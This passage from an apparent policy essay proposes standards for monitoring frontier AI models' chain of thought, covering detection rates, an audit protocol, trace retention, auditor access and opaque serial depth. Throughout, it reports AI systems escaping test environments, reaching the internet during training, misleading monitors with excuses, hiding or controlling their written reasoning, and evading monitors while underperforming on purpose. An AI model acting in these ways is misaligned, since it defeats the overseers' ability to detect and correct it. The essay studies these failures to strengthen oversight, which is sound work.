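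Even g-mean² can be the same for monitors with very different false alarm rates. A monitor with 82% detection and 1% false alarms would score about 0.81, the same as one with 90% detection and 10% false alarms. In a month with a million sessions, the first would raise about 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100,000, so a combined score can't replace separate limits on the two rates. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, reports the rates separately. Its monitor raised almost no false alarms for any model, so readers can tell that differences in score came from detection.

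The number of test cases also affects how precise the result is. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 planted cases, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. OpenAI requires at least three cases of the relevant behaviour before it reports an outcome-property result. Three cases are very few to base a pass mark on, because a monitor that catches only half of such cases would catch all three one time in eight.

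A detection rate also depends on both the quality of the monitor and the readability of the model's reasoning. One laboratory could reach 90% with an excellent monitor and unclear reasoning, and another with a mediocre monitor and clear reasoning. Testers would have to run the same monitor on both sets of traces to compare the models, and both monitors on the same traces to compare the monitors. OpenAI partly did the first in 2025, when it scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models alongside its own, but it could include only outside models whose full reasoning was available.

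### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that neither faithful reasoning nor successful monitoring guarantees the other, and they offer a case study in each direction. If they are right, a standard can't be simplified by letting one result stand in for the other.

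In one study, a model analysed code for possible security flaws, and three other AI models judged its analyses as a jury. When the researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is some evidence that the analyses reflected the model's computation. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but its verdict exactly matched the human one only 42% of the time. Approving every analysis would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a confident explanation of a memory error that could not happen. Two human experts agreed moderately well, which suggests that the jury was responsible for the mismatch.

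The other study planted a cue, a claim that an expert favoured a wrong answer. A monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, including the 11 in which the cue had changed the answer. Seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the written reasoning was faithful. The monitor didn't need that reasoning, because it had the correct answer and a simple check of the model's final choice would have worked equally well. On Davies and Bearman's indicators, detection was perfect but uplift was zero.

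These are small studies of fairly small open models, and the evidence for faithfulness in the first study is modest. Grading a technical analysis is also a different task from spotting an agent that writes "Let's hack", so the jury's poor result is weak evidence of how well monitors catch openly written plans. The underlying point still holds, since a monitor can fail to understand an honest explanation, and it can catch misbehaviour from clues unrelated to the explanation.

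Guan and colleagues argue that requiring complete faithfulness is unnecessarily strict. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, which makes its reasoning slightly unfaithful, but any monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. This argument is a good reason to base the pass mark on detection, but a weaker reason to drop faithfulness tests altogether, because detection tests cover only the misbehaviour that testers provoke, and unfaithful reasoning could be an early sign of problems outside those tests. If detection falls, faithfulness scores can also help show whether the model's reasoning or the monitor got worse.

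Li and colleagues want every claim about oversight to come with a short statement of which property it concerns, what evidence the researchers examined, and which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. A laboratory that reports 90% detection, for example, would state whether its monitor read raw traces or summaries, and whether it had tested the monitor on realistic internal sessions or assumed that a benchmark result would carry over.

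### Fixed tests or a free choice?

Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of test to each developer. The researchers they consulted favoured this, mostly so that laboratories could adopt better methods as they appear. It should also make the indicators harder to game, since companies would have no single benchmark to optimise for. Davies and Bearman add that if a company artificially improved one indicator, poor results on another might reveal it.

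A fixed public test can become unreliable. Much of OpenAI's suite is now public, so a laboratory could train its model to mention hints on problems resembling those in the suite, without making it more open elsewhere. This could also happen by accident if the test problems ended up in the training data.

But free choice makes a different kind of gaming easier. A laboratory can run several tests and publish only the best results, without having to train anything. If its monitor scores 95%, 91%, 88%, 72% and 40% on five tests, it could report the first two and claim an average of 93%, when the full average is about 77%. OpenAI published its very low score on one sycophancy test, but a less candid company could have left that test out. Free choice also penalises honesty, because a company that picks hard tests looks worse than a rival that picks easy ones. Davies and Bearman themselves complain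 that the lack of standard methods makes comparison difficult, and their detection indicator requires a shared set of threats.

A fixed core with optional extras would therefore be better. An outside body would define the threats, the reasoning settings, the minimum number of cases and the two error rates, and every laboratory would run the same tests. As in the legal design described earlier, the individual cases would stay secret and change regularly. Laboratories could add newer tests, and the body could move the best ones into the core. The body would also run one reference monitor on every laboratory's traces to compare the models. It would test each laboratory's own monitoring system separately to see how well it works in practice. An open model might make the fairest reference monitor, because rivals could reasonably suspect that an OpenAI model was best at reading reasoning in OpenAI's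 style.

Changing the test cases makes trends harder to follow, because the new cases may be easier or harder. To correct for this, testers could use a method from exam boards and run the old and new cases on the same model, with the same monitor. If the score is 90% on the old cases and 84% on the new ones, they know that the new set is harder, and that the same drop at another laboratory doesn't mean its monitoring got worse.

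Secret test cases protect less well against a model that games the test itself. Astra's measured monitorability on one coding test fell when OpenAI prompted it to appear less monitorable, but prompting it to appear more monitorable had no such effect.

Monitorability is also hard to measure in a well-behaved model. A monitor's detection rate can only be measured when the model misbehaves, and models may misbehave less often in tests as their training improves. Testers can tell a model to misbehave, as OpenAI did when Astra showed little inclination to attack a decoy system on its own. But a model that is following instructions may write about its plans more openly than one that has chosen to break the rules. Tests of harmless properties, such as whether the model used a hint, would still produce enough data, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well these tests predict failures in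 real use.

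## What would a standard monitoring protocol require?

Besides a shared detection test, a monitoring standard would require laboratories to agree on which sessions to monitor, how quickly to respond to alerts, and what they may do to a model's reasoning during training. As of early December 2026, no government, standards body or group of laboratories appears to have published a complete protocol.

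Two documents come closest to describing a standard monitoring protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) that developers publish standard tests of monitorability, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", prefer designs that force a model to write out long reasoning, and consider monitorability when they choose algorithms and data. The brief contains no numbers, and its advice on training and design applies only "all else equal". In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power.

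The example protocol below draws on these documents, other proposals and existing practice. Nobody has adopted it. The 30-minute limits come from OpenAI and the 72-hour limit comes from New York's RAISE Act. The other numbers are illustrative. Asterisks mark the clauses that outsiders would find hardest to check.

| Clause | Rule | Evidence from the laboratory | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
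| 1. Scope* | The protocol covers every frontier model, released or not, that can run code or use tools, whether in training, testing or staff use | A list of models and internal uses, with the computing time for each | Compare the list with the scheduler's records |
| 2. Coverage | A monitor screens at least 99% of sessions from start to finish | The session log and a separate count of jobs | Sample the log, and try to hide actions from the monitor |
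| 3. Detection and false alarms | Staff receive alerts for at least 90% of harmful sessions of each kind, and for at most 1 in 10,000 harmless ones | Monitor settings, test results, and every alert with the decision on it | Plant harmful sessions and reread dismissed alerts |
| 4. Response | An alert reaches a person within 30 minutes of the action, and the run pauses if nobody clears the alert in the next 30 | Times of actions, alerts and responses | Hold unannounced drills |
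| 5. Retention | The laboratory keeps raw traces for 13 months in storage that it can't edit | Storage settings and the fingerprints of the records | Request old sessions at random |
| 6. Training* | Nothing that affects a model's reward reads its chain of thought, except in declared cases | Training code, grader inputs and a list of exceptions | Change the reasoning and see whether the reward changes |
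| 7. Retesting | The laboratory repeats its tests before a changed model or monitor goes into wider use | A test report for each version | Match the versions in use to the reports, and repeat one test |
| 8. Failures* | The laboratory reports failures to the auditor within 72 hours and publishes totals every quarter | A register of failures | Compare the register with alerts, drills and staff interviews |

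### Which sessions count as monitored?

OpenAI's own documents show how easily a rule can leave out internal use. Its September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, covers released models but internal ones only "in some cases". In practice, OpenAI monitors more than either document covers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The specimen's scope is based on this practice.

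The threshold "as capable as Sol" works inside OpenAI, but other laboratories can't easily apply a threshold based on a rival's model. The training-compute thresholds in EU and Californian law would be a reasonable start, though a small model that learned from a larger one might fall below them. The auditor also has to find uses that the laboratory left off its list. The scheduler's records show that a job ran, but they may list an agent's work on a secret project as routine maintenance.

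The share of sessions a lab can claim to monitor depends on what counts as monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI first uses classifiers to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and only the sessions they flag go on to models that read the written reasoning. OpenAI could therefore truthfully claim almost complete coverage even if no monitor read the reasoning in most sessions.

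This is a sensible way to save money, but a plan the classifiers miss may never reach a model that could detect it. A laboratory should therefore report coverage separately for each layer and have a full monitor read a random sample of the sessions that the first layer passed. If the classifiers missed 100 harmful sessions in a million, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can't rerun the first layer from the traces alone, because that layer needs the model's internal activity, so this part of the test has to run on the laboratory's own systems.

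A monitor can also miss part of a session. In their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to Reuters. A session with 1,000 actions could count as monitored even if the monitor missed 300 of them. The specimen therefore counts a session as monitored only if the monitor screens all of it, and requires the auditor to attack the monitor as well as sample its log.

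### How good must the monitor be?

The specimen applies the 90% minimum to each kind of misbehaviour, not to an average. OpenAI's monitors look for about six kinds. Suppose the auditor plants 200 sessions of each kind and allows up to 12 misses per kind. A monitor with a true detection rate of 90% would pass any one test about 3% of the time. One with a true rate of 95% would pass any one test about 80% of the time, but would pass all six only about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing all six, a laboratory would need a true rate of about 97% for every kind. The auditor could allow more misses, but then more monitors below the 90% minimum would pass.

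The auditor must test the same monitor that the laboratory uses, with the same inputs, because the inputs can greatly affect how many violations it misses. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a result from the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Neither result would meet the specimen's minimum. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the drop or say how many records the test included, so the exact figures may not mean much. But the result fits with the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's excuses misled Anthropic's monitor.

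The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A laboratory could add a second monitor from another family. To avoid sending its raw traces to a rival's servers, it could run an open model on its own machines.

Another problem with planted sessions is that agents often suspect a test. Exame reports a November study in which OpenAI measured how often six models wrote down this suspicion. In one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track this suspicion and set thresholds that block further progress. The auditor should at least report detection separately for sessions in which the agent wrote that it suspected a test, since those results may not carry over to ordinary work.

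OpenAI also recommends a live monitor with a high detection rate (recall), but a standard has to limit false alarms too. At the specimen's limit, a million harmless sessions a month would produce about 100 false alarms, which would take roughly 33 hours to review at 20 minutes each. If ten other sessions were harmful and the monitor caught nine, about one alert in 12 would be real. The auditor can measure false alarms from the laboratory's actual alerts, but has to reread a sample of those staff dismissed, in case some were real.

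### How quickly must people respond?

OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts runs from when its system surfaces a concern, so OpenAI could meet it even if the monitor took six hours to detect the problem. In the specimen, the time runs from the agent's action instead.

These limits seem achievable. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped.

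Even so, an agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in the hour before the run paused. A standard should require a monitor that blocks the most dangerous actions before they happen, as Anthropic's live classifier does for attempts to escape a test environment. For everything else, the pause should be automatic, which OpenAI also recommends.

Auditors can test this clause better than most other clauses. They could plant a session at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time each step. Every drill would interrupt real work, so the laboratory and the auditor would have to agree in advance on the number of drills, but not on their timing.

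### How long should laboratories keep the traces?

OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing a transcript after the system saves it. A standard also has to set a minimum retention period. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack nearly two months after its agents first used their message board, so a laboratory that deleted its traces after 30 days would have lost the earliest ones. Keeping traces for thirteen months would let an annual auditor sample the whole year, and the laboratory could keep flagged sessions longer.

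Storage would cost very little. If a million sessions a month averaged 100,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, 13 months of text would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The bigger problem is the risk of a leak, which grows with the size of the archive. EU data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it, so a standard should include a reason for keeping the data for the full 13 months.

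The archive has to contain the original text. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI added "plain-language interpretations" to the reasoning it quoted in one incident report, presumably because the original was hard to follow. These interpretations help readers, but an auditor who had only them couldn't tell whether they left anything out.

### The rule on training

The training clause is the hardest to check. It is probably also the most important, because breaching it can teach a model to hide the plans that the monitor is meant to detect, as OpenAI's 2025 experiment with penalised reasoning showed.

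The Forum advises against training the chain of thought for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. An auditor would struggle to apply this because it depends on why the laboratory did the training. OpenAI recommends that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, have no access to the model's reasoning. This is much easier to audit because an auditor can establish what text a grader received without knowing the laboratory's motives.

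The auditor could take a finished training session, replace the reasoning with unrelated text, leave the actions and answer unchanged, and send it back to the grader. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is reading the reasoning. To check earlier training, the auditor could search saved grader inputs for passages from the model's chains of thought.

But that test covers only graders. A laboratory could also shape the reasoning by training a model on examples of tidy reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, or by choosing the version whose reasoning looks most reassuring. To detect either practice, an auditor would need access to training data, records of decisions and the people who made those decisions. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research training data and intervention records, according to ITPro, so such access is possible. The public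 would still have to trust the auditor, because these records reveal how a company trains its models and would probably stay confidential.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally broken the rule against grading reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this only because it built an automated system. Anthropic's accident exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three models, including Mythos. If either company had signed a statement before these discoveries that it never graded reasoning, the statement would have been honest but false. A standard should therefore require automatic checks of grader inputs as well as a signature.

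Redwood examined OpenAI's evidence on whether the accident had damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A standard could require this kind of outside review after every breach.

The rule also means that a grader, which can't see the reasoning, will sometimes reward cheating that the reasoning would have exposed. OpenAI wants graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, but under its own rule the graders would have to recognise the exploit from the actions alone. A laboratory can reduce this problem by letting a separate monitor read the reasoning and report faulty tasks for staff to repair. It should record each repair, because repairs based on the reasoning may indirectly put pressure on it.

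The Forum acknowledges a bigger exception for process supervision, in which developers reward individual steps of a model's reasoning. This might make models safer, and the Forum accepts that it could be worth using even if it makes them harder to monitor. The specimen therefore allows declared exceptions, but the laboratory should have to test monitorability before and after each one, because otherwise it could use "all else equal" to excuse almost anything.

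### When should a laboratory test again, and what must it report?

OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Testing at these points is sensible but may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that could work for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

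A laboratory should therefore retest whenever a change could make an old detection rate misleading, even if the model stays the same. Such changes include new tools, longer sessions, a different reasoning setting or a new monitor. The auditor can use fingerprints of the model files to check that each version in use has its own report. Changes in how staff use a model are harder to detect, though the session log should show longer sessions or a new tool.

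*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) suggests that a laboratory first show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then show that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible. Planted sessions provide evidence only for the second claim. To support the first, testers would have to repeat their tests of dangerous capabilities with the chain of thought turned off. If a model could plan a cyberattack without writing out its reasoning, a 97% detection rate on its written plans would be much less reassuring.

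If a model or monitor fails a retest, the laboratory should restrict the model until it passes. This rule would let an auditor enforce the Forum's advice to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The Forum gives the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

The last clause covers failures of the protocol itself, including a lapse in coverage, an unanswered alert, an accidental breach of the training rule, and any serious incident that the monitor missed. OpenAI's September guidelines have a section on investigating misalignment incidents, but a common standard also needs to cover failures that caused no harm. If monitoring stopped for a weekend and nothing happened, other laboratories could still learn from the cause.

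Outsiders can't easily tell whether a register of failures is complete, since a monitor that misses an attack leaves no alert to check the register against. But the auditor knows about the failures in its own drills. If nobody answered a planted alert and the register doesn't mention it, other failures are probably missing too. Private interviews with staff would help the auditor find failures that happened outside the drills.

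### Why laboratories keep the reasoning secret

Several of these tests require raw traces, which laboratories have good reasons to protect. Rivals could use them for distillation, which means training their own models to imitate another model's output. Traces make better training material than answers alone because they show how the model reached those answers. They can also contain dangerous information, for example if a model works through part of a method for making a toxin before refusing.

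Laboratories draw the line in different places for their customers. Ansari found three policies as of May 2026:

- Anthropic lets customers choose between the raw reasoning, a summary, and a signature that contains no readable reasoning.
- OpenAI provides only summaries, as a deliberate safety choice.
- Google shows the full reasoning in its Agent Studio console, but software that connects to its models directly receives only a signature.

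If Ansari is right about Anthropic, the risk of copying can't be an absolute barrier, since Anthropic accepted it despite publishing a warning about distillation. But customer access is a poor basis for a standard. A researcher could test Anthropic's reasoning in bulk but would have to judge OpenAI's from summaries, which may leave out a relevant sentence. A company can also change its policy at any time, and customer access doesn't cover the internal sessions that the protocol is about.

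Monitoring also raises privacy concerns. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to review user conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details first but admitted that some personal data might get through, especially in shorter chats. Reasoning traces can also contain personal data, because they often repeat what the user wrote. Internal sessions should contain less customer data, although an agent that fixes a billing system or sorts staff email may still see a lot of it. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy more directly than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

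The Forum has a different reason for not recommending that companies publish their models' reasoning. If the public could read every trace, companies would be under pressure to make the traces presentable, and might train their models to produce less embarrassing reasoning. Embarrassing reasoning is useful to a monitor, so companies should not have a commercial reason to remove it. This is the best argument for some secrecy, because it would apply even if laboratories had no rivals and the traces contained nothing dangerous or private.

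### Access for qualified outsiders

Davies and Bearman recommend that only qualified outsiders be allowed to see raw traces. Under this rule, auditors could read the traces inside the laboratory and publish the coverage, detection and response figures. This would remove most of the copying risk and limit how many people saw dangerous or personal material. It would also reduce the pressure to tidy the reasoning, as long as auditors didn't publish awkward passages for effect.

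Some of the arrangements already exist. Four companies shared raw traces with METR for its Frontier Risk Report, and Google DeepMind says it may share them when this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cool-off periods. A cool-off period would be particularly useful if it stopped an auditor from joining a laboratory's rival soon after reading that laboratory's traces.

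However, a laboratory shouldn't decide which auditors are qualified, as OpenAI does for Transluce's team. A public body could license auditors instead, as California plans to do, and let a laboratory reject one only for a stated security reason. The auditor should also choose which traces to read, since a secure room protects the laboratory's secrets equally well whoever picks them.

Access also has to cover the auditor's tools, because people can't read a million sessions without help from AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Exame reports that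 the institute found this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction is understandable if the alternative was to send the traces to another company, but it could leave an auditor with the same blind spots as the laboratory's own monitor. An open model on a sealed machine inside the laboratory would avoid both problems, though it might be less capable.

Under these conditions, restricted access is better than publication or complete secrecy. It would let auditors check most of the specimen, but they couldn't verify the training clause from raw traces alone. A trace with no sign of a harmful plan could come from a model that had no such plan or from one that had learned not to write it down. To tell the difference, a qualified outsider would also need the training records, which laboratories guard even more closely than the traces.

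## What if models stop writing down their reasoning?

A harmful plan can also be missing from a chain of thought because the model worked it out without writing anything. As of early December 2026, no company had confirmed using a design built for unwritten reasoning in a frontier model. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all acknowledged that their most powerful models were becoming harder to monitor.

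### How a model can reason without words

In an ordinary Transformer, only the written text carries results from the last layers back to the first, one token at a time. This channel is narrow because a choice among 150,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the lists of numbers that pass between layers can hold many thousands of bits.

Latent reasoning lets a model carry more information from one step to the next by keeping its reasoning in numbers instead of words. In COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, the model feeds the last layer's numbers straight back in as its next input instead of producing a token. It can repeat this many times before it writes a word, and a monitor would have nothing to read during those steps.

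A milder change is a looped architecture, which runs the same layers several times before the model picks each token. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more unwritten reasoning between tokens. A forum post, *Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent*, compares looping to a knob that a developer can keep turning up. Some looped models can indeed vary the number of loops after training, so an auditor who approved such a model at two loops would have learned little about how it behaves at eight.

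### Measuring the longest unwritten stretch

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure how much unwritten reasoning a model's design allows. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, they define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step.

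Only steps that have to wait for one another add to the depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Depth is a sensible measure here because the steps of a plan usually depend on one another. If widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, shallow computations can't solve some planning problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a shallow network to struggle to do much planning between two tokens.

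A simplified version counts layers. If a model has 100 layers and runs them once per token, it can do 100 steps between written words. If it loops them four times, it can do about 400. Other designs differ far more:

| Design (invented examples) | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once per token | 100 layers |
| 25 layers, looped four times per token | 100 layers |
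| 100 layers, looped four times per token | 400 layers |
| 100 layers, with 1,000 hidden thoughts before the answer | 100,000 layers |
| Any model that keeps an unreadable memory between tasks | No fixed limit |

The ordinary model in the top row can also do 100,000 layers of computation by writing 1,000 tokens, but a monitor can read its progress after every 100 layers. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since 25 layers run four times are only as deep as 100 layers run once.

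Counting layers is imprecise because a "layer" has no exact definition. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. For a standard Transformer, they estimate the depth as roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Four loops would raise it to 34,400, about twice the depth of any open model that reasons in text. Doubling the length of the text would add only 100.

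The answer depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can interpret what it passes from one revision to the next. If they can't, its depth is roughly 48 times as large, though in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes. Even readable drafts may not explain much. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* rates the model as less transparent than an ordinary one and describes how it can use words at the end of a draft to choose earlier ones.

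Sheffield and colleagues try to leave less room for judgement. They count a step as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. The developer must also not have added other kinds of output, such as raw numbers or invented symbols, or retrained the model to use its words to mean something else. An auditor could check all this from the design and training plan before training starts, which isn't possible with a detection rate.

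The drawback is that ordinary training doesn't change a model's depth, even if reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Depth therefore indicates how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and testers still have to measure how openly it writes. Depth can also overstate that capacity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has a high depth because of long chains of operations that each take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their definition. They are more worried about Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, whose design they think makes monitoring somewhat harder.

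### What the laboratories have reported

The most detailed evidence is about OpenAI's Astra. When OpenAI released the model in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Most of the decrease is explained by Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. But on two tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's even when their chains of thought were of similar length. In one of these tests, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons Astra gave looked independent of that opinion.

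These results from OpenAI's system card compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of competition maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of chains of thought that obeyed an instruction about their form or content (OpenAI's test, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
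| The same ability in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate underperformance that a chain-of-thought monitor caught after testers told the model to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The maths result may be the most important, because a model that can solve harder problems without writing down its reasoning can probably also plan more that way. The institute also ran this test, and warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, so the true increase could be smaller. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but Astra could still leave its chain of thought empty.

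OpenAI uses "controllability" to mean a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought. The tests use harmless instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters. Astra did this throughout a physics calculation and still got the right answer. When told to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly. A monitor can put less trust in text that a model controls this well.

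Before Astra, OpenAI thought models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring. It had found that models had less control when they reasoned for longer or went through more post-training. Astra still has less control when it reasons for longer, but its control increased during reinforcement learning.

Astra sometimes used that control without being asked. In one test, testers instructed it to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. They didn't ask it to hide anything, but it wrote down much less of its reasoning, and some of its successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack.

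There is still a limit to what Astra can hide. OpenAI asked it to work on software while secretly solving maths problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Hard tasks therefore still seem to force a model to think in text, but fewer tasks now count as hard. A safety case that assumes a model must write out its reasoning to carry out a certain kind of attack needs fresh evidence for each new model.

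OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning could receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Tests that measured actions directly are more convincing. On very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut, Sol made a substantial attempt to use it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

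The other two companies have reported similar findings. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, is "more challenging compared to past models". Google DeepMind also described Argon's chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", so the decline may be milder than Astra's. Anthropic has also raised concerns, particularly about its Mythos-class models, the most powerful it makes. The causes may differ, since Anthropic accidentally exposed some of Mythos's reasoning to graders during training. The companies use different tests, so nobody can say which of the three models is hardest to monitor.

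### Is Astra's design to blame?

Press reports in September suggested Astra has a looped architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes OpenAI's response as vague. The company said it would deploy the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. In November, Davies and Bearman wrote that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the looped design.

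TNW (2026) covered an exchange about Astra between Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both had signed Korbak et al. (2025), which recommended that developers weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

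If that is right, Astra can't be doing thousands of hidden steps between words. But it could still be looped, and GPT-4, a 2023 model, is an odd baseline. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Ordinary models have deepened so slowly that even a doubling would equal years of growth.

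OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent. However, its statement about architecture doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing, which extra depth would most directly improve. OpenAI also found that the two abilities rose together. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but think greater depth could be a significant part of it. To investigate further, outsiders would need to know at least the depths of Astra and Sol, and OpenAI hasn't published either.

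### Banning certain designs

A common standard could forbid designs that allow too much unwritten reasoning. Auditors could enforce this before a laboratory spent heavily on training, and they wouldn't need to agree on how to test a monitor.

A cap on depth would do this better than a ban on looping, because it would treat equally deep models alike. A ban would forbid the model with 25 layers looped four times but allow an ordinary stack of 400 layers. Since GPT-4's design is secret, the standard could set the cap as a multiple of the depth of a named open model.

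If the press reports are right, a ban on looping would have stopped Astra. If Pachocki is right, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would not have stopped it, and Astra would have become harder to monitor without breaking any rule. A cap would work better against extreme designs, because a model with 1,000 hidden thoughts would exceed any reasonable limit even if the measurement were off by 50%.

Laboratories could also get around a cap. Agents that shared their internal numbers might be able to communicate secretly with only a small increase in depth. A laboratory could build a very deep model for internal use and train a shallower one to imitate it. Sheffield and colleagues worry that the shallower model could inherit skills such as hiding messages in its chain of thought, so a cap should apply to internal research models too.

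A cap could also block a design that turned out to be safe, for example because researchers had learned to read its internal numbers. It therefore seems best to set the cap high and use it as a backstop.

### Requiring disclosure

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should reveal:

- They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, and outsiders would verify the figures. This covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes.
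- They would publish their evidence on how easy these models are to monitor. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.
- They would publish a policy stating which designs could make monitoring harder, what evidence would show that such a design doesn't, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

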